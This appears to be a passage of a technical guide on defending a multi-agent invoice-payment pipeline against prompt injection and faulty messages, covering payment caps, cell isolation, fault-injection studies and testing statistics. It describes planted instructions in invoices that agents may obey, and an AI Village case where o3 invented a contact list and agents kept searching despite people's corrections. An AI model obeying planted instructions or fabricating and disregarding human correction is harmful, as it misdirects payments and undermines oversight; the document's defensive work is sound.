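Even a short planted instruction can pass through any opening the designer has left for legitimate work, such as free-text notes about a supplier that one cell sends to another. By contrast, a wall or a limit can stop water or excess traffic, because these do harm through their volume.

Closing the routes between cells keeps an infected cell from infecting the others, but it doesn't stop an attacker from writing to all of them. An attacker can easily send the same invoice to ten inboxes, and if all the cells run on the same model, they may all obey the instructions in it.

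Circuit breakers also need different triggers. An ordinary breaker counts errors and missing answers, but an agent that obeys a planted instruction usually returns a well-formed answer on time, so the breaker records a success. A breaker for the Payer should respond to the agents' actions, for example by tripping when a day's payments reach twice the cell's usual total. Only a person should be able to reset it. If a successful trial payment reset it automatically, an attacker could wait for that payment and let it go through normally.

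### The largest loss in the invoice pipeline

The company could give each batch of suppliers its own cell with all six agents. Each cell would keep the boundary around the Approver and the Payer. If the company pays 400 suppliers a total of 20 million euros a year and splits them into ten cells of 40, it pays out about 80,000 euros per working day, or 8,000 per cell.

To find the largest loss, the designer should assume that an attacker controls every agent in a cell and that the other safeguards have failed:

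largest loss = cells affected × daily payment limit per cell × days until someone stops the payments

The daily limit has to allow for busy days. A single pipeline might need a limit of 150,000 euros, a little under twice its daily average. Each cell needs a proportionally higher limit, say 25,000 euros, because a few large invoices can fall on the same day and a cell has fewer small ones to balance them. The table assumes that staff take two days to stop the payments.

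| Design | Total daily limit of the affected cells | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Single pipeline | €150,000 | €300,000 |
| Ten cells, one affected | €25,000 | €50,000 |
| Ten cells, all affected | €250,000 | €500,000 |
| Ten cells, all affected, with a company-wide limit | €150,000 | €300,000 |

Cells reduce the largest loss from 300,000 euros to 50,000 if the failure stays in one of them. If it reaches all ten, the largest loss rises to 500,000, because the attacker can also use the spare capacity in every cell. The company should therefore ask its bank to enforce a separate limit of 150,000 euros a day on all the cells together. A single cell can use up at most a sixth of that, so it can't stop the others from paying their suppliers.

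A person would have to release any invoice above 25,000 euros. Stopping bad payments after one day instead of two would halve every figure in the last column and would probably cost less than running twice as many cells.

The router should assign invoices by supplier. If it assigned them at random, the four invoices for 9,000 euros from the dishonest employee's friend would have only a one in 1,000 chance of reaching the same cell, and probably no Checker would see the pattern. The router also shouldn't use a language model, because the model would have to read strangers' emails on behalf of every cell. The company can give each batch of suppliers its own email address and let an ordinary program sort the mail.

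AWS recommends a table of exceptions that sends particular customers to particular cells, for example to quarantine them. The company could use one to keep new suppliers in an eleventh cell with a limit of 2,000 euros a day until staff confirm who they are.

Even so, the friend could register four companies and have each send one invoice, and those invoices might go to different cells. Catching this requires some information from every cell. An ordinary program can compare bank accounts, addresses and tax numbers across all suppliers and hold payments to any that match, without passing text between agents in different cells.

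## Testing the design before and during use

Payment limits cap the largest loss, but most of the design depends on assumptions about how the agents will behave. A tester can check those assumptions on the test copy of the pipeline.

### Five tests in order

The tester should first confirm that the channels meant to be closed are closed, because supposedly isolated agents have found ways to exchange messages, and an undiscovered channel would distort every later result. *AgentLeak* (2026), a benchmark for leaks of private data, checks agents' messages and memory as well as their final output, whereas AgentDojo and several other benchmarks check only outputs.

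Next, the tester plants honest mistakes in invoices that the pipeline normally handles correctly, because otherwise a failure might have another cause. *Aegis*, a method for studying which agent caused a failure, also plants errors in successful runs, and has produced 9,533 runs labelled with the faulty agent and the type of error. The company can also replay real mistakes from its own records. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) recommends replaying past failures and planting faults wherever one agent delegates to another, since an error can seem more authoritative each time an agent relays it.

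The tester then plants harmless marker instructions, such as the code word described earlier. Each trial needs a new random marker, because an old one left in the supplier notes could look like a fresh infection. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) takes the same precaution with the markers it uses to audit how developers use private documents in training. A marker provides no evidence if the agent never reads it, as *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) points out about markers used to trace agents to their owners. If 100 of 300 markers were in attachments that the Reader never opened, the tester has run only 200 trials.

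After that, the tester drops, delays, repeats, shortens or alters messages. Finally, the tester runs the same cases with each link on and off and compares the results. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that inserts faults in messages, model calls and tool calls, and keeps matching records of normal and faulty runs. People still have to compare the records.

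### What happens when messages break

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, studied faulty messages in more than 29,000 runs. Their 100 tasks covered online shopping, website administration, Reddit, software repair and office work, and the agents ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash or one of two Qwen models. In the main experiment, a message could go missing, arrive too late, lose part of its content, have its content altered, or be replaced by an outdated copy. Across the study, the researchers planted faults when an agent requested work, when a tool returned a result, and when a worker handed over its evidence.

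One study compared three workflows. In the chain, a planner instructed a worker, which sent its evidence through a verifier to a decision agent. The "flat" workflow kept this chain but also sent the worker's evidence directly to the decision agent. In the hierarchy, a supervisor instructed the worker and judged the evidence itself. When messages were broken, the flat workflow completed 53.0 per cent of tasks, compared with 3.3 per cent for the chain and 3.2 per cent for the hierarchy.

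The size of that gap depends on where the researchers planted the faults. Five of the six fault conditions in the main experiment affected the handoff of evidence, which the extra link bypasses. When evidence went missing in the handoff, the extra link raised success by about 66 percentage points. When a request or a tool result went missing earlier, the link changed success by less than one point, because both routes then lacked the same information. Switching models rescued at most 4.5 per cent of failed runs, while switching to the flat workflow rescued 19.3 to 27.0 per cent. The choice of faults probably favoured the flat workflow in that comparison too.

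Agents sometimes recovered from a fault by fetching the information again. In one set of 110 website-administration runs that lost a tool result, the agents later received another table in 82 runs and succeeded in 74 of them. They failed in all 28 runs where they did not receive another table.

Incomplete messages were the hardest fault to notice. Of the failures they caused, 76.2 per cent gave no immediate sign of trouble, compared with 26.3 per cent for altered content and none for evidence that never arrived. The extra link barely reduced these silent failures, which occurred in 16.6 per cent of runs with it and 17.6 per cent in the plain chain. However, Zhou and colleagues defined failure strictly, and counted some runs with correct final answers as failures because required evidence was missing.

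They also tested two protections. The first, resending lost messages and ignoring duplicates, raised success from 0 to 100 per cent when messages went missing or arrived twice. The second, checking the evidence and fetching it again if it was incomplete, raised success from 55.6 to 100 per cent when part of a message was missing. Of 106 failures without protection, the first fixed 67.9 per cent and the second fixed the rest, with no overlap, so a system needs both.

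Fetching evidence again works only if the new copy is sound. When the same fault affected the new copy, all 18 runs of the chain failed. In the invoice pipeline, if the Extractor misread the invoice, asking it to resend its record would only repeat the error, so the Checker should go back to the invoice.

A correct final result can also hide earlier errors. In one test of the flat workflow, every run with a planted fault succeeded, but in 97.2 per cent of them an agent had accepted incorrect evidence. *MASIF* (2026) likewise examines errors in both successful and failed runs. The tester should therefore record what each agent accepted, as well as whether the company paid the right supplier.

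### Faults inside the agents

In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) planted 15 types of fault by changing prompts, rewriting agents' outputs and misdirecting messages. They tested three systems, each with GPT-5 and with DeepSeek-V3, both now well behind the best models. MetaGPT is a chain of agents that writes code. In Camel, two agents work together to shop online. In Table-Critic, a judge checks answers to questions about tables and sends wrong ones back for correction. For each fault, they measured the share of normally solved tasks that each system still solved.

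With faulty plans, MetaGPT's share fell as low as 43.8 per cent, while Table-Critic's stayed above 89 per cent. Jia and colleagues conclude that loops of checking and revision are safer than chains. That is plausible, but the systems also did different tasks, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the loop from the effect of the task.

Openness helped when information went missing. MetaGPT still solved more than 90 per cent of its usual tasks, compared with about 67 per cent for Camel, because MetaGPT's agents could look up the missing facts in a shared pool of messages. Such a pool would also carry planted instructions, but the experiment did not test this. MetaGPT also solved more than 93 per cent when the researchers duplicated or misdirected messages, because ordinary software filtered them out. The other two systems had no comparable message system to test.

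The most damaging fault combined errors in one agent's output with a prompt telling other agents to trust that output without checking it. MetaGPT then solved nothing. Table-Critic solved 70.6 per cent of its usual tasks on DeepSeek-V3 but only 6.3 per cent on GPT-5, because DeepSeek-V3 often ignored the instruction and GPT-5 followed it. A single sentence in the Checker's prompt could therefore stop it from checking, and a model that follows instructions more closely may make this worse. The company should repeat the test with honest mistakes whenever anyone edits a prompt.

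Jia and colleagues also measured recovery in stages. The systems repaired every faulty tool call they detected, but in the worst case they finished only about 61 per cent of those tasks correctly. A tester who counts only repairs would overestimate how well a system recovers.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose the Reader receives a marker in each of 300 trials and no other agent ever repeats it. If the true rate of spread were 1 per cent, the chance of seeing none in 300 independent trials would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent. The tester can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below about 1 per cent. For *n* trials without a success, the upper limit *p* solves

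(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 / *n*

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback) points out that the standard formula for confidence limits fails when no events have been observed. It would give a margin of error of zero, as if the tester had proved that spread was impossible.

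The rule assumes independent trials. If the tester tries 30 different instructions ten times each, and each instruction either always works or never does, the 300 trials count as only 30, and the upper limit is about 10 per cent.

The result also covers only the kinds of attack the tester tried, and a real attacker can keep changing the wording until something works. In the study of assistants linked by shared documents, it took thousands of runs to find an instruction that spread on one model, so a tester who stopped after 300 might have found nothing. A 1 per cent success rate may still be unsafe, because an attacker who makes 60 attempts a year has about a 45 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The tester would need about 3,000 clean trials to show that the rate is below 0.1 per cent.

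### Deciding whether to keep one link

Suppose a much larger American company runs the same pipeline and is deciding what the Reader may send the Checker. All figures are invented. Each month, 200 invoices contain errors that cost $400 each if nobody catches them, and attackers make five injection attempts that cost $50,000 each if they succeed. The tests have measured how many errors each version of the link helps to catch and how many attacks it lets through, compared with having no link.

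monthly value = (share of errors caught × 200 × $400) − (share of attacks passed × 5 × $50,000)

| Link | Errors caught | Attacks passed | Savings | Expected loss | Monthly value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 60% | 30% | $48,000 | $75,000 | −$27,000 |
| Typed fields | 45% | 2% | $36,000 | $5,000 | +$31,000 |
| No link | 0% | 0% | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Typed fields are the best choice, even though they miss 30 errors a month that free text would catch. Free text would be better only if the company faced fewer than about ten injection attempts a year.

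The company doesn't need to know the rates precisely. If the 2 per cent came from two successes in 100 trials, the true rate could be as high as 7 per cent, but typed fields would still be worth $18,500 a month. They would lose money only if more than 14.4 per cent of attacks got through.

### Losses that later savings cannot repay

In an average, enough good months can make up for a large loss. Suppose one successful injection in 100 drains the company's account, costs $3 million and forces it to close. The average value of typed fields falls only to about $28,000 a month, so they still look like the best choice. But the company has a 0.1 per cent chance of closing each month, or about 11 per cent over ten years, and after closing it can't collect any more savings. Leaks of private data and injuries to people raise the same problem, because later savings can't undo them.

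The company should therefore set a hard limit on losses before it compares averages. For payments, the bank's daily cap can be that limit, provided the company could survive the largest loss it allows. If the company can't limit the loss this way, it should close the link even if keeping it is better on average.

### Signs to watch for in use

Tests can't cover everything the agents will encounter, so the company also needs to watch for signs that they share too little or too much information.

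| Sign | Possible problem | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Agents repeat work that others have finished | Too little sharing | Whether they could see the earlier result |
| Errors come to light only at payment or when a supplier complains | Too little sharing | Which earlier agent lacked the evidence |
| Several agents use identical, unusual wording | Too much sharing | Whether it came from one email or note |
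| Agents that often disagreed suddenly agree | Too much sharing | What each answered before reading the others |
| Agents send messages or open files for no clear reason | An unknown or misused channel | Which services and files they have in common |

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes how a shared file created false agreement in an experiment called AI Village. While several agents were organising an event, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Claude Sonnet then created an empty file with a matching name, and every agent that found the file took it as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real.

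Each sign can have an innocent explanation. Agents on the same model may choose the same words without communicating. Repeated work can also have several causes. The MAST taxonomy, introduced in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, drew on more than 1,600 annotated runs. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, notes that it separates an agent that repeats a step from a conversation that starts again, and that the two need different fixes. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) matches planted faults to the traces they leave in logs, such as a 15-second gap when a tool responds slowly.

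The company should record how often each sign appears in a normal month and retest the relevant links when that number changes. It can use the alert settings described earlier only when there is evidence that an instruction has crossed the boundary.

### Controls inside one company and between companies

Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, wrote their report for the Australian government. Many of the measures they recommend for agents run by one organisation match the design of the invoice pipeline, including handoffs with fixed fields, checks on each stage's output, and the ability to return to an earlier state. They also advise testing the whole system in a sandbox, starting with a few agents and planting faults such as contradictory tool results.

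Many of the silent failures that Zhou and colleagues found involved messages that were in a valid format but lacked required content. Fixed fields alone don't prevent this, so the program that checks the invoice record should reject blank fields as well as unrecognised ones.

Reid and colleagues also recommend testing the people who oversee the agents by adding known errors to their queue and counting how many they catch. The invoice pipeline depends on staff to review held invoices and release large payments. If they approve everything when the queue is long, sending them more invoices adds little protection. Reid and colleagues suggest setting a maximum workload for each reviewer and slowing the agents down when the queue exceeds it.

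A company has less control when another organisation runs some of the agents. This can happen without the company deciding on it, for example when a supplier starts using an agent to write its emails. The company can't inspect or restart that agent. Even a typed field can cause problems if the two sides understand it differently, for example if only one of them assumes that an "amount" includes tax.

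Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations that have agreed on shared rules use common definitions, monitored channels, and labels that show where data came from as it passes between agents. They also recommend joint tests and shared incident reports. If a joint test isn't possible, a company can build agents that imitate its suppliers' agents, but the results depend on how well the company guesses their behaviour.

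Neither side can reverse a completed payment or a data leak on its own. They therefore also suggest that both agents confirm the terms before a deal and that the organisations allow a cooling-off period afterwards. Strangers have agreed to nothing, so when dealing with them a company should assume that any agent may be hostile and should tightly restrict what its own agents can do. The invoice pipeline already treats incoming email this way.

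Reid and colleagues leave each organisation to choose among these controls. They acknowledge that agents need to share context to coordinate and that the same channels can leak private information, but they don't measure how much error correction each control prevents. A company would have to test its own links to find out. Suppliers' agents will also change without notice, so the company should rerun the same test cases regularly and compare the results with earlier ones.
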